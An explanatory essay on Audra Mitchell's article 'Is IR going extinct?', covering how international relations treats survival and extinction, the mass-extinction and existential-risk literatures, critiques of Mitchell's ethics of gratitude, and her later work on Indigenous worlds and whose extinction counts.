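# Audra Mitchell's "Is IR going extinct?" and extinction as a problem for international relations

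## What problem did Mitchell raise for international relations?

*Is IR going extinct?* is an article by the political theorist Audra Mitchell about extinction and the academic study of world politics. Mitchell argues that international relations (IR) has no framework for thinking about extinction, even though survival is the discipline's central concern. Scholars in the field have treated extinction as death on the largest possible scale, which Mitchell considers a misunderstanding. The *European Journal of International Relations* published the article online in 2016 and in print in 2017 (volume 23, issue 1, pages 3–25).

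Mitchell earned a doctorate at Queen's University Belfast in 2009 and worked at St Andrews and York before moving to Canada. When the article came out, she held a chair in global governance and ethics at the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Waterloo, Ontario. According to Wilfrid Laurier University, she now holds its Canada Research Chair in Global Political Ecology and studies how colonialism, racism and ableism drive patterns of extinction. Two years before the article, she described a new project on mass extinction and global ethics in a short note, *The meaning of extinction?* (2014).

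This account of the article rests on its abstract, on Mitchell's own restatement in *‘Posthuman Security’* (2017), and on quotations by other scholars.

### A discipline built on survival

IR scholars study war, security and order among states. States have no authority above them to protect them from one another, a condition the field calls anarchy. A state that misjudges its neighbours may cease to exist. Martin Wight, a British theorist, wrote in 1966 that "international theory is the theory of survival". He reasoned that revolution and civil war are extreme cases in domestic politics, but their equivalents are ordinary in politics between states. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, traces the same assumption through most schools of IR before and after Wight.

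Realists, who explain world politics by power and fear under anarchy, most openly treat survival as the basic goal of politics. Kenneth Waltz saw survival as the basis of state action, because a state can safely pursue other goals only once it is secure. Hans Morgenthau thought the first job of any political organisation was to keep its members biologically alive. Their rivals disputed almost everything else in realism but did not challenge this assumption. Constructivists hold that states' interests come from their dealings with one another, but Alexander Wendt, the best-known constructivist, still assumed that states want to survive before any dealings begin.

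From the 1990s, many scholars shifted their attention from the state to the person. The human security approach asks what threatens the lives of individuals, groups and societies, who may have more to fear from their own government than from a foreign army. Ken Booth added that security requires more than staying alive, and described it as "survival-plus". Bill McSweeney objected that survival comes first "only in the uninteresting sense" that a dead person can do nothing. Scholars of ontological security, meaning a stable sense of who one is, found that states sometimes protect their identity at the expense of their physical safety. But in Considine's reading, even these critics mostly changed the answer to who or what should survive, and seldom asked what survival is or why it should come first.

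Nuclear weapons extended the question to humanity as a whole. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in 1952 and the Soviet Union followed in 1953; by 1959 the American stockpile had grown from 832 weapons to 12,305. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in 1955 that survival would be "the twin brother of annihilation". Each superpower now depended for its survival on being able to destroy the other, and neither could protect its own people from destruction. Some strategists tried to define what surviving a nuclear war would mean. Glenn Snyder said in 1961 that the winner would be the side whose power relative to its opponent had improved. Herman Kahn's test was whether the survivors could regain "a reasonable facsimile of a Russian or American standard of living". Both tests measure what is left after a war, so neither can be applied if nothing is left.

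### Nuclear winter and omnicide

Mitchell's two examples of how IR has handled extinction come from this nuclear debate. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields rises into the upper atmosphere and dims the sun for years, so crops fail and famine spreads far beyond the countries at war. E-IR's *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* cites a 2019 model by Coupe and colleagues in which a war between the United States and Russia cools the Earth's surface by an average of 10°C.

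Researchers disagree about how many people a nuclear war would kill. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins 2025) compares the main estimates. Xia and colleagues put the dead at over 2 billion after a war between India and Pakistan, and at over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and a milder outcome. Even the higher figure could leave about 3 billion people alive. Nuclear war is the picture of extinction that IR scholars know best, but on present models it probably would not kill everyone, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it unlikely to cause human extinction directly.

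In the abstract, Mitchell lists "omnicide" and "nuclear winter" as cases of treating extinction as a "superlative of death". "Omnicide" joins the Latin word for "all" to the ending of "homicide" and "genocide", and means the killing of everyone. It fits Mitchell's complaint because it presents the end of humanity as a crime with a perpetrator and a very large number of victims. The word is still used, as when Political Reflection Magazine's *Nuclear Weapons and Putin's War* (2023) sets out the anti-nuclear view that state security "ultimately rests on the threat of nuclear omnicide". Nuclear winter fits the complaint less well, since it concerns the conditions that keep people alive as well as a death toll. Considine reports that in the article itself Mitchell allows that nuclear winter may come close to the understanding IR lacks, but doesn't discuss nuclear politics further.

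The work of earlier realists complicates any claim that the discipline missed the problem. Morgenthau, a central figure in IR, complained in 1961 that people still thought of nuclear death as "only a quantitative extension" of earlier destruction. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, quotes the remark and describes how Morgenthau and the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr came to consider some form of world government as the solution. John Herz, another realist, later proposed a discipline of "Survival Research". These men saw that the scale had changed the problem, but their answers were still plans for surviving, so Mitchell's main charge stands.

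### Is a sixth mass extinction under way?

Mitchell starts from two bodies of work outside IR. Conservation biology is the older and better documented of the two. A mass extinction is a geologically brief period in which a large share of species disappears. A common threshold is at least 75 per cent. Five have occurred in the past 500 million years, and the latest, 66 million years ago, killed all the dinosaurs except birds. If a sixth occurs, humans will have caused it.

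Most current figures come from the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which sorts species by their risk of dying out. In December 2026 it had 50,633 threatened species, up from 40,084 in 2021, according to the Serbian news report *Broj vrsta kojima preti izumiranje porastao za 10.000 za pet godina* (2026). That is 28 per cent of the species assessed so far. Part of the rise must come from IUCN adding species to the list, which covered 163,022 in mid-2024 and 175,909 in an earlier 2026 update described by the website Artensterben. Many species not classed as threatened are also declining. Sixty-one per cent of bird species have shrinking populations, up from 44 per cent in 2016, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally*.

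Threatened species are still alive, however, and the count of those already gone is much smaller. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found 989 extinct species in the mid-2024 list, which works out at about 0.6 per cent of those assessed. Their main interest was in genera, the groups of related species one level up. In 2023 Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich had argued that genera of land vertebrates were vanishing at an accelerating rate, as part of a mass extinction that was "destroying the conditions that make human life possible". Wiens and Saban widened the search to all plants and animals and got a very different picture:

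- They found 102 genera lost since 1500, or 0.45 per cent of the genera assessed. Birds and mammals made up more than half of them, and even there the loss was under 2 per cent.
- About three-quarters of the lost genera had lived only on islands.
- The worst decades were the 1870s, the 1890s and the 1900s, and the rate has fallen since.

They concluded that losses this low seem "inconsistent with a mass extinction event". A second study by the same pair, in October 2025, suggested the same for species. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) cautions that ecosystems are still deteriorating in ways extinction counts cannot capture, as populations shrink and the same few species spread everywhere.

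Ceballos and Ehrlich stood by their view, telling CNN in a report carried by KVIA that the Earth is losing species and genera much faster than at any other point in the last million years. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ceballos and Ehrlich compare the speed of loss with normal times, while Wiens and Saban look at the total lost. Wiens and Saban also point out that rates measured over centuries tend to look faster than rates measured over millions of years of fossils. Robert Cowie, a biologist at the University of Hawaii, objected on different grounds, writing that playing down the sixth mass extinction "gives support to those who would happily allow it to happen" (quoted in The Spectator Australia, 2025). That may be a fair political concern, but it isn't evidence about species loss.

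Better evidence for the alarmed side concerns species and extinctions that nobody has counted. Wiens and Saban admit that IUCN has assessed only 2,532 of 89,311 insect genera. According to *Extinction accounts*, a 2026 paper on the tree snails of French Polynesia, shell collections suggest at least twice as many mollusc extinctions as the Red List records. This doesn't close the gap, because even doubling the number of extinctions on the mid-2024 list would bring the loss to only a little over 1 per cent of assessed species.

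The stronger argument is that a decline in the old kind of loss is a poor guide to the next century, because the threats have changed. Invasive species caused most of the old island extinctions, but habitat loss is now the greatest threat and climate change may become a major one. Wiens and Saban say much the same. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, also from 2026, estimates that the planet is warming ten times as fast as it did during a well-known hot spell about 56 million years ago, too fast for most land species to adapt. *Don't Forget the Past!*, another 2026 paper, describes losses on land as "on track to rival" the five great extinction events.

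By the 75 per cent threshold, no sixth mass extinction has happened, and whether one has begun depends on forecasts. Mitchell carefully writes in the abstract that the Earth "may be entering" such an event, which is consistent with this. A reader in 2016 would probably have thought the biology more settled than it now looks.

### What counts as an existential risk

The other body of work is research on existential risk, which philosophers did much to start and which scientists and policy analysts have since joined. Its researchers study threats that could end or permanently cripple the human future, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroids and artificial intelligence. Their estimates can differ widely. For engineered pathogens, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report one judgement that full human extinction is extremely unlikely, and another, by the philosopher Toby Ord, that puts the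 risk as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century.

Existential risk is defined more broadly than the risk of human extinction. Nick Bostrom's definition covers "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and also the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for desirable development. Ord defines it as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Both definitions include a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia, even though people would go on living in either case. Writers often equate existential risk with extinction risk. E-IR, for example, repeats Ord's wording and in the next sentence explains it as a risk that can lead to human extinction.

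The definitions are also narrower than the biologists' subject, because they cover other species only so far as the future of humanity, or of intelligent life, depends on those species. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey by Kareiva and Carranza, who argue that human civilisation would survive biodiversity loss short of unlikely extremes, such as losing 90 per cent of it. On that view, three-quarters of all species could vanish, enough for a sixth mass extinction, without an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's or Ord's sense. Mitchell's abstract brings the two literatures together under a single "global extinction crisis", although they use the word "extinction" for different losses.

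### The missing framework

Mitchell argues that both literatures undercut the ideas of survival and security on which most of IR depends, and that IR scholars have nothing adequate to say about either literature. They can discuss who should survive, against which threat and by what means, but they have no developed account of what it is for a whole form of life to end. Mitchell thinks this is more than an oversight. As Considine reports the argument, extinction is a normative taboo in IR, which scholars committed to survival are unwilling to face. Mitchell calls that commitment a "dogma".

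Cameron Harrington's *The Ends of the World* (2017) also found few analyses in IR of the Anthropocene, the proposed name for the period in which human activity alters the whole Earth, and called this perplexing in a field so preoccupied with crisis. Some years later, E-IR still described IR and existential-risk research as largely separate communities. It proposed that IR theorists add threats to the human species to the dangers they already study, which Mitchell would regard as a continuation of IR's existing approach.

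The title has a double meaning. IR could go extinct because people do, leaving no states or relations among them to study. It could also go extinct as a discipline worth consulting, if its scholars keep promising a security that the planet will not provide. In the 2017 restatement, Mitchell wrote that "security as stasis is not feasible" on a changing and volatile Earth. The *European Journal of International Relations* had already run a special issue in 2013 called *The End of International Relations Theory?*. Daxecker, Freyberg-Inan and colleagues recall in *Introduction* (2020) that its editors asked whether the field's theoretical disagreements had become too deep to resolve. Mitchell was asking about a more literal ending, and also co-wrote *Planet Politics* (2016), a manifesto "from the end of IR".

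## Why does Mitchell say extinction is not death on a larger scale?

In the abstract of *Is IR going extinct?*, Mitchell calls the idea that extinction is death on a larger scale "a profound category mistake", a philosopher's term for treating something as if it belonged to a kind it doesn't belong to. Gilbert Ryle's example is a visitor who tours every college and library in Oxford and then asks where the university is. Mitchell wants to reject the conclusion that IR needs no new theory of extinction. That conclusion would follow if extinction were just the largest possible number of deaths, because whatever keeps people alive would also prevent extinction, and scholars who study survival would already be studying how to prevent it.

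### The argument in steps

1. IR scholars treat extinction as the "superlative of death", so that it differs from a war or a massacre only in how many die.
2. Death happens to living individuals.
3. Extinction negates a form of being, along with everything that form might have become.
4. Adding up things that happen to individuals never yields something that happens to a form of being, so IR scholars have put extinction in the wrong category.

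Mitchell doesn't state the point about individuals in the abstract, but her contrast between "ontic" and "ontological" terms depends on it. Ontic questions are about particular things that exist, such as whether a given animal is alive, while ontological questions are about what it is to exist at all. Mitchell treats life and death as ontic, and extinction as ontological, a matter of "be(com)ing and negation". The spelling of "be(com)ing" covers both what a form of life is and what it might have become.

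Mitchell defines life forms in the article, and *How should IR deal with the “end of the world”?* (Simangan, 2023) quotes the definition. They are "beings whose particular relations (with beings like and unlike themselves)", bodily form, life processes and senses "drive them to alter their conditions in distinctive ways" so that they "survive collectively across time". No single animal can survive in this collective sense alone. The definition also includes relations with other kinds of being, so a life form can suffer damage while all its members are still healthy. Although Mitchell objects to making death the measure of extinction, she still identifies life forms by how they survive.

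### The last frog

An invented example, not Mitchell's, shows the difference. Suppose a species of frog lives on one island, where for thousands of years about 10,000 of the frogs have died annually and about 10,000 young ones have replaced them. Then a fungus arrives, and eventually only one old female is left, in a zoo. The day she dies, there is one death, compared with about 27 on a typical day before the fungus. But no frog of her species will hatch again, nothing will eat the island's insects in quite the same way, and the species will never evolve into anything else. The conservation biologists Soulé and Wilcox made this point: "Death is one thing; an end to birth is something else" (quoted in Wienhues, Baard and colleagues, 2023, *The ethics of species extinctions*).

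Now suppose the fungus only makes the frogs sterile. Every frog lives out its natural lifespan, but the species still ends. A species can therefore go extinct without any extra deaths, and it can also survive thousands of deaths a year. This is good support for Mitchell's claim that extinction and death are different in kind.

It is also unclear whether the species ended on the Tuesday. Finkelman, in *On the Death of Species*, sets out three senses of "extinct" that the philosopher Delord distinguished. The frogs became functionally extinct when they stopped contributing to the island's ecosystem, and demographically extinct when the last one died. They will be finally extinct only when the information needed to produce more of them is gone, which frozen cells might delay. Jørgensen, in *Extinction and the End of Futures*, likewise treats extinction as a long and perhaps reversible transition,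 with "a potential future cutoff" at the end. For van Dooren (2026), who writes of extinction's "dull edge", the unravelling starts well before the last death and continues long after. His starkest case is the decline of India's vultures, which affected people's health, livelihoods and religious practices as well as other species.

Some philosophers who take species seriously would still object to the word "category". Holmes Rolston thinks of a species as a historical form of life that its members inherit and pass on, which is close to Mitchell's view. Yet he describes extinction as the death of that form and calls human-caused extinction a "superkilling". If a species is something like a living thing, then extinction is a death, and IR scholars have merely overlooked the species as a victim. Wienhues and colleagues report wide criticism of the comparison between species and living beings,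 which helps Mitchell's case.

Philosophers who hold that only individual creatures matter morally pose a harder problem for Mitchell. They can agree that the end of the frogs differs in kind from the death of a frog, but deny that the difference matters, since no frog is worse off in the version where the frogs are sterile. Their focus on deaths and suffering is deliberate. Mitchell's four steps concern what extinction is, while these philosophers are asking what is bad about it, so she needs a separate reason to care about the loss of a form.

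### Five theorists of the inhuman

Mitchell turns to what she calls the inhuman, meaning the geological, cosmic and other forces that came before human life, exceed it and may end it. In the paper's abstract, she names five theorists who have quite different views of a world without humans.

Quentin Meillassoux uses the distant past to argue against the view, common in philosophy since Kant, that people can know the world only as it relates to thought and never as it is in itself. Scientists can date events from before there was any thought, using evidence such as the decay of radioactive isotopes. The Earth formed about 4.56 billion years ago, and Meillassoux wants a plain yes or no to whether that happened, but his opponents have to say that it happened "for us". Woodward (2012) explains in *The End of Time* that Meillassoux thinks this addition deprives the scientific claim of its meaning.

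Jean-François Lyotard wrote a fable about the death of the sun, roughly five billion years from now. In it, all of modern science and technology is secretly preparation for an escape from Earth, and whatever escapes may not be human, or alive in any sense people would recognise. Woodward stresses that Lyotard didn't endorse this story. He presented it as a fantasy belonging to the present technological and capitalist system, and feared that such development would discard suffering, childhood and sexual difference, which he regarded as conditions of thought and art. *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe* quotes him asking "not that it be believed, only that we reflect on it".

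Ray Brassier drew a bleaker conclusion from it. Even minds that outlived the sun would end when the universe ran down. Brassier argues that because thought is certain to end, it is already just another perishable thing, and philosophers should stop treating it as the condition of everything else. In an email that Anarchai (2011) published, he explained that by "extinction" he meant not only the end of biological species but also the end of a philosophical picture in which life gives rise to thought. He also admitted that his book *Nihil Unbound* "equivocates in a dangerous and misleading fashion between the logical and the ontological", so anyone who wants to draw an ontological lesson from the book has to take that equivocation into account.

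Colebrook (2014), in *Death of the PostHuman*, is closer to the biologists. She distinguishes three senses of extinction: the sixth mass extinction, the human destruction of other species, and "self-extinction", the human capacity to destroy what makes people human. In the part of her introduction reproduced in Synthetic Zero's *Framing the End of the Species* (2020), she pictures a layer of rock that records human activity long after humans have gone, with no geologists left to read it.

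The geographer Nigel Clark considers what humans owe to the world that preceded them. As Mitchell reports his argument, people depend on conditions created by inhuman forces and by earlier life forms, most of them now extinct, while the Earth depends far less on people.

These five thinkers make different arguments. Brassier and Meillassoux are mainly arguing about thought, which the loss of a frog species doesn't threaten. A humbling view of the cosmos also doesn't lead by itself to any particular ethics. Brassier celebrates nihilism, while Lyotard wanted to resist the future his fable describes. Of the five, only Clark reaches a conclusion anything like Mitchell's.

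### Gratitude in place of security at all costs

That conclusion is an ethics of gratitude. In the 2017 restatement, which follows Clark closely here, Mitchell presents existence as a gift to humans and to every other creature now on Earth. She argues that people should be grateful for it and stop struggling to secure it at all costs and resenting that it ends. She calls the political side of this cosmopolitics, a politics that recognizes that people make a shared world with other beings and forces.

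For Mitchell, gratitude may also involve welcoming new worlds and beings, such as transhumans, hybrids and "post-human organisms", including some that "endanger existing forms of human life". She accepts that this could mean thinking about a world without humans. She concedes that many security theorists will find this stance "frightening and counter-productive", but says it would free them to cherish life on a volatile planet.

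Mitchell also objects to security on more practical grounds. She thinks drawing a tight boundary around "humanity" and guarding what is inside makes people less safe, because it cuts them off from the relations that keep them alive and from the knowledge of how to maintain those relations. Efforts to protect other species can go wrong in a similar way. She argues that conservation schemes that convert biodiversity into financial instruments condemn every form of life to "survival mode".

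How radical Mitchell's claim is depends on what she means by survival "at all costs". Hardly any government pursues survival that way, since they all trade it against money, liberty and votes. If she rejects only this extreme version, most IR scholars could agree with her without changing much. Rejecting the aim of keeping humanity going would be a radical claim that needs a much longer defence than she gives in the restatement. Her welcome for beings that endanger human life suggests that she means the radical claim.

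The language of gifts is also a little strained. People normally feel grateful to someone who meant to help them, and the extinct microbes that filled the air with oxygen did not mean to help anyone. Perhaps "appreciation" is a better word, but people can appreciate something and still fight hard to keep it.

### Existential-risk theorists also deny that extinction is just many deaths

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

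In a world of eight billion people, the 99 per cent war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds another 80 million deaths. Someone who counted only the dead could not agree with Parfit. On this view, the last step is so bad because survivors could have rebuilt and had a long future. Nick Bostrom later estimated that future at no fewer than 10<sup>16</sup> human lives, or ten million billion, and called the estimate conservative.

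So leading writers on existential risk already reject the belief that Mitchell finds in IR. This doesn't refute her, since her charge was against IR scholars, but it does mean that a scholar could avoid the mistake by reading Parfit, without adopting her ontology. Mitchell could fairly reply that Bostrom still counts individuals, even if they haven't been born yet, and that he considers only intelligent life. But she doesn't make this reply or mention Parfit in either the abstract or the restatement.

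Parfit's guess about most people turned out to be right. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of his question to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. They also asked 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, some of them recruited through an effective altruism newsletter. They lowered the share of people killed from 99 per cent to 80, to make recovery more believable, and replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. Each participant in the two public samples saw one of five versions of the question. The students and the 71 saw either the basic version or the one with a happy future.

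The table gives the percentage who thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent. It covers only those who had ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, as most did.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | Risk-reducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44 | 35 | – | – |
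| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very long and happy future if humanity survives | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Mitchell's diagnosis fits the public much better than it fits existential-risk theorists. When people imagine human extinction, they mostly picture people dying. The zebra result is the most interesting for her argument, because many more people saw something special in the loss of the last fifth when the victims were zebras. People seem to understand the loss of a kind of being, but to overlook it when their own kind is dying. The sterility version supports the same interpretation in Britain, but the smaller American effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The happy-future result is harder to interpret because participants in that version also learned that extinction would destroy all human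 knowledge and culture, so the promise of happiness may not explain the whole effect.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) later asked how much people care about extinction in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In two American samples (185 and 251 people) and one Chinese sample (143), between 66 and 70 per cent said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, and between 21 and 27 per cent said it would be neither good nor bad. The loss of all human progress, a duty to future generations and the pain of those who died were among the reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad. People can evidently see more than death in extinction, at least when researchers give them a list of reasons.

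However, they don't put preventing extinction first. The Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent, and their median answer for how high it would have to be before prevention became society's top priority was 30 per cent. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 per cent. The 251 Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

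Coleman and colleagues then tried to shift these priorities in two experiments. In one, with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a threat to a single city of a million people. This lowered the median chance they required from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent but did not change their priorities. In the other, with 568 Americans, a short course in multiplying probabilities by stakes had no effect on priorities either.

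None of these participants were IR scholars, and a survey can't settle what extinction is. But the rankings suggest that the public doesn't put security above everything else when thinking about human survival. If doing so is a dogma, as Mitchell says, it seems to be one held by specialists.

### Does gratitude leave a reason to resist?

If a company were about to drain the frogs' last pond, an ethics of accepting finitude and welcoming whatever comes next would sound convenient for the company. Rolston can avoid this problem because he distinguishes natural extinctions, which make way for new species, from human-caused ones, which cut off that possibility. Mitchell does not make this distinction in her remarks on gratitude.

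Her texts do offer grounds for a reply. In the restatement she describes worlds as "distinct" and "irreplaceable" and says that harm must be understood in relation to them, so destroying one is a harm whatever follows it. She also says that the posthumanist discussions she took part in, which questioned the human as the fixed centre of politics, "are not anti-human". Someone who cherishes a gift also has a reason not to let others wreck it, although Mitchell doesn't spell this out.

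Theriault and Mitchell (2020) later gave the best reply, in *Extinction*. They treat extinction as violence that particular social and economic systems inflict, and they want concepts that recognise the capacity of life forms to "resist the violences that threaten them". They add, "We are not asking readers to disregard dire warnings about mass extinction". This answers the problem raised by the pond example, because people can be grateful for existence and still stop the company.

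The reply works by moving away from the inhuman, though. Nobody can resist the death of the sun, and it does no one violence. Once extinction has culprits and victims, it also looks more like the crime that "omnicide" names, which was one of Mitchell's examples of how not to think about extinction. One can probably be grateful for what no one can prevent and still resist what someone is doing, but Theriault and Mitchell don't say how to tell the two cases apart.

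These texts contain no answer to the problem of new beings that endanger human life. Mitchell gives no test for when to welcome such a being and when to fight it, and she does not say who could accept the danger on behalf of people who would rather go on living.

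## Whose extinction, and which worlds, count?

Mitchell's work had already been changing for some years when she and Theriault wrote about extinction as violence in 2020. In the IR article she asks what extinction is, while her later writing turns to who is going extinct, who is causing it, and whether "humanity" is a fair name for either group. The dates matter because it is easy to read her later answers back into the article.

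### From species to worlds

In the article's abstract, Mitchell relies on five theorists of the inhuman, none of them Indigenous. In 2016, the year the article went online, she also published *Beyond biodiversity and species* in *Theory, Culture & Society*. In it, she argues that counting biodiversity and species, as conservationists usually do, misses much of what extinction destroys.

In the restatement of October 2017, Mitchell wrote that posthumanists owe an "unacknowledged debt" to Indigenous philosophy. She took the point from her collaborator Zoe Todd, who had argued in 2014 that posthumanists ignore the Indigenous roots of some of their main ideas, such as a community of many species. Mitchell also cited Juanita Sundberg's complaint that posthumanists assume a single reality, which different cultures merely interpret. That assumption makes it easy to suppose that Western scientists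 know the world and everyone else has beliefs about it. Mitchell instead holds that one planet contains many worlds, each a distinct and irreplaceable web of relations among humans and other beings.

Mitchell may have made these points earlier, since E-IR's *Author profile* lists an essay of hers from January 2016 with almost the same title. But even in the 2017 version, she describes rethinking extinction with Indigenous communities as work in progress, so it would be wrong to credit the IR article with the results.

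Mitchell published the results in 2020, in the entry with Theriault and an article with Aadita Chaudhury, and then at full length in *Revenant Ecologies* (2023). The book's central idea is (bio)plurality, which she offers as an alternative to biodiversity. An official who thinks in terms of biodiversity can add up species, put a price on them, and let a company destroy one wetland if it pays to restore another. As Fibisan (2024) explains in a review of the book, Mitchell thinks such offsets cannot make up for the loss, because it includes "irreplaceable relationships" among beings who shared a place.

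A revenant is someone who comes back. In a book review for *Environment and Security*, Duffy (2024) stresses that Mitchell has in mind a homecoming, in which people, animals and ecosystems reclaim possible futures, rather than a restoration of nature to some earlier date. One practical form of this is returning land.

Mitchell objects in both the article and the book to treating extinction as a very large number of deaths, but for different reasons. In the article, she considers it a category mistake. In the book, Fibisan reports, she objects to the idea of "megadeath" because it presents extinction as something that happens to beings rather than something done to them. The two objections are independent. If the death of the sun ended all life on Earth, only the first would apply, because no one would have caused the extinction.

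### What is wrong with "humanity"?

Theriault and Mitchell start from David Wallace-Wells's essay *The Uninhabitable Earth* (2017), which warns of mass death from climate change and belongs to a genre they call "apocalypse porn". They ask who is dying, and who is making the Earth uninhabitable for whom. Wallace-Wells ends hopefully, saying that "we" engineered this doomsday and will surely engineer a way out. Theriault and Mitchell think this "we" almost certainly means modern Westerners, who can enjoy the thrill of doomsday from a safe distance.

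Their best argument comes from the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte. Accounts that place the end of the world only in the future, as Wallace-Wells's does, leave out what colonialism has already destroyed. Whyte writes that some Indigenous peoples already live in "what our ancestors would have likely characterized as a dystopian future", because colonisers occupied their lands for centuries and wiped out plants and animals on which their ways of life depended. Political Theology Network's *Narrating Catastrophe* similarly cites the historian Gerald Horne, who calls settler colonialism an apocalypse.

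Theriault and Mitchell also object to presenting humanity as one "undifferentiated victim" of ecological collapse. If everyone is equally a victim and a cause, nobody in particular has to stop causing the damage. They hold Western colonial and capitalist systems mainly responsible, and add that people have long used talk of inevitable extinction to write off Indigenous peoples, along with wolves and bison. Their objection is fair for climate change and habitat loss, for which some people bear far more responsibility than others, but it has little bearing on extinction caused by an asteroid.

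In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) examine popular writing on human extinction and global catastrophe, and ask "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" They conclude that the genre's real concern is "the task of securing white futures", and they look for fairer futures in the work of Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. Chipato and Chandler doubt that such alternatives escape modern patterns of governance.

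There are historical reasons to distrust the word "humanity". In *Colonial Ends/Ends of Life* (2022), the philosopher Ben Woodard draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to explain how Spanish conquerors could doubt that the Aztecs were human. For the conquerors, being human depended on being rational, which biological likeness didn't prove. They treated a narrow idea of the human as universal, and Mitchell and Chaudhury think that writers on extinction are repeating the mistake.

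But "securing white futures" is a claim about motives, and the abstract offers no evidence that only white people are concerned about extinction. The Chinese participants in Coleman and colleagues' survey were about as likely as the Americans to call human extinction bad, although the Chinese sample was small. According to Political Theology Network, apocalyptic visions have fuelled Native resistance as well as settler conquest. *Apocalypse from Below* places Mitchell and Chaudhury among green thinkers who believe apocalyptic language encourages authoritarian and discriminatory responses to the climate crisis, but notes that other theorists now defend it.

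### If everyone goes extinct, every world ends

Woodard, who wasn't writing about Mitchell, warns against confusing apocalypse with extinction. He takes the distinction from Thomas Moynihan's book *X-Risk*, in which apocalypse is the sense of an end and extinction is the end of sense. People can live through the end of their own world, or watch someone else's world end, and tell others about it. They can also experience going extinct, but nobody can experience being extinct.

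In *What is the plural of Apocalypse?*, Carey argues that the end of a world is always the end of *the* world for the people whose world it is. That may well be how it feels, but Potawatomi scholars are still here to write about what happened to their people, and after human extinction no one would be left to write anything. Woodard understands why peoples who have survived genocide might regard extinction as a Western category, but still thinks it is a mistake to deny that extinction is universal.

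So people can worry about extinction without favouring any one world, since it would end them all. Mitchell's own hopes depend on avoiding it, because peoples and animals can come back only if some survive. This is a strong reply to the idea that fear of extinction is just fear for white futures. But it doesn't settle who should decide which risks are worth running, or who should pay to reduce them.

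Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, take up those questions from inside existential-risk research. They describe the field's leading school as a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts:

- transhumanism, which values the exploration of posthuman ways of living;
- total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest possible sum of well-being, whoever has it;
- strong longtermism, which in some situations gives the far future priority over people alive now.

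Few people hold all three views. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Yet these views shape the definition of existential risk, which depends on how much future value a disaster would destroy.

Cremer and Kemp argue that scientists can study what might cause a catastrophe or an extinction without first agreeing on why extinction would be bad or what kind of society is best. They treat those as ethical questions, and they want a much wider public to help judge which risks are worth taking. They expect most people to agree that extinction is worth avoiding, but to disagree about much else.

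This meets much of Mitchell and Chaudhury's complaint without accusing anyone of serving whiteness. It probably wouldn't satisfy Mitchell, because Cremer and Kemp want to consult only living humans, and her worlds also include rivers and dogs.

### One person in a hundred survives

This case and the next two are invented. Suppose a pandemic kills 99 per cent of humanity. The 80 million survivors take up hunting and gathering, and their descendants live contentedly that way for a million years without returning to farming or industry.

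Some people survive the pandemic, so humanity isn't extinct. If the survivors had rebuilt, a risk researcher would call the pandemic a global catastrophe. Because they never do, it counts as irrecoverable collapse, which ÓhÉigeartaigh lists alongside extinction as a form of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp find this classification odd. Toby Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a collapse, but they think he doesn't explain why farming would bring people closer to fulfilling their potential. They note that Nick Bostrom's original definition of existential risk puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction by nuclear war.

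A defender of the definition could reply that hunter-gatherers can't deflect an asteroid. That is a good reason to want technology, but it doesn't make their million years a failure.

If only 80 million people survived a catastrophe, a conservationist who looked only at species would see little loss. That is a healthy population for a large mammal, and many wild animals would recover once the farms and fishing fleets were gone. Someone who thinks in terms of worlds would want to know who the survivors were, even though the death toll would be the same. Parts of many worlds might continue if the survivors came from everywhere, but if they all came from one country, nearly every other people's world would end.

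In a 2008 book chapter, the economist Robin Hanson made a real proposal for a disaster of this kind. He pointed out that a hundred survivors couldn't support industry, and perhaps not even farming, and suggested that planners could "stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", who would wait underground until it was safe to come out. Mitchell and Chaudhury wrote that he "quite literally" suggests imprisoning and enslaving living people of colour to regenerate whiteness. In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson replied that he meant to hire such people on terms they would accept, and didn't much care about their race. He also asked how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

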